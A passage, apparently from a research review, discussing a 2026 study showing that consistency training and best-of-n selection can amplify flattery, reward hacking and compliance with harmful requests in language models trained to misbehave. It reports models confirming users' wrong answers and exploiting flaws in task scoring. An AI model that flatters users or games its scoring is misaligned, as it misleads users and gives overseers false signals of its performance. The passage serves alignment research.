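so the training target is right less often than the model was. If the model learns to match it and the developer repeats the process, accuracy falls to about 28 percent and then 20. A model that starts at 60 percent improves by the same amounts. In both cases its attempts agree more and more often.

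*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) proves a similar result for methods that sample several answers and keep the one that scores highest on some measure, such as the model's confidence. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, these methods make bad answers more common, and sampling more answers increases the effect. For example, suppose half of a model's replies are flattering and it is always more confident in those. If it samples three replies and keeps the one it is most confident in, that reply will be flattering 87.5 percent of the time.

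They then tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. To produce flattery, they trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too. Consistency training reduced this flattery in only 25 percent of 174 runs. It reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 63 percent of 175 runs.

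Both of Irpan and colleagues' methods increased flattery on average in these models, by 10.0 points for the one that trains on words and 18.8 points for the one that trains activations. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models, which usually answered plain questions well, whereas these models already tended to flatter and often produced the bad behavior on plain questions too. Africa and Mani's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because their example of a plain question only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which gives the model no opinion to agree with.

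Averaged across the methods, consistency training raised flattery by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but barely changed it in versions already trained to follow instructions. The risk is therefore greatest when developers apply such training early, before other training has discouraged flattery.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable behaviors and weakens brittle ones. Flattering replies tended to follow one template of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. Their numerical evidence is indirect because it compares a small model's replies with a large model's, rather than comparing one model's replies to different wordings of the same prompt.

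Selecting the highest-scoring answer also explains less of the change in behavior than their theorem might suggest. In most of their tests, the scores were only weakly related to bad behavior. A control that trained models on their own most probable answers, with no selection, also reduced reward hacking. Much of that improvement therefore came from retraining on the model's own text. The control left flattery nearly unchanged, which suggests that choosing or revising answers contributed to the rise in flattery.

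Consistency training also affected behavior it didn't target. On a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The additional fine-tuning may have caused this rather than the pressure to be consistent, but a developer who measured only consistency would miss it.
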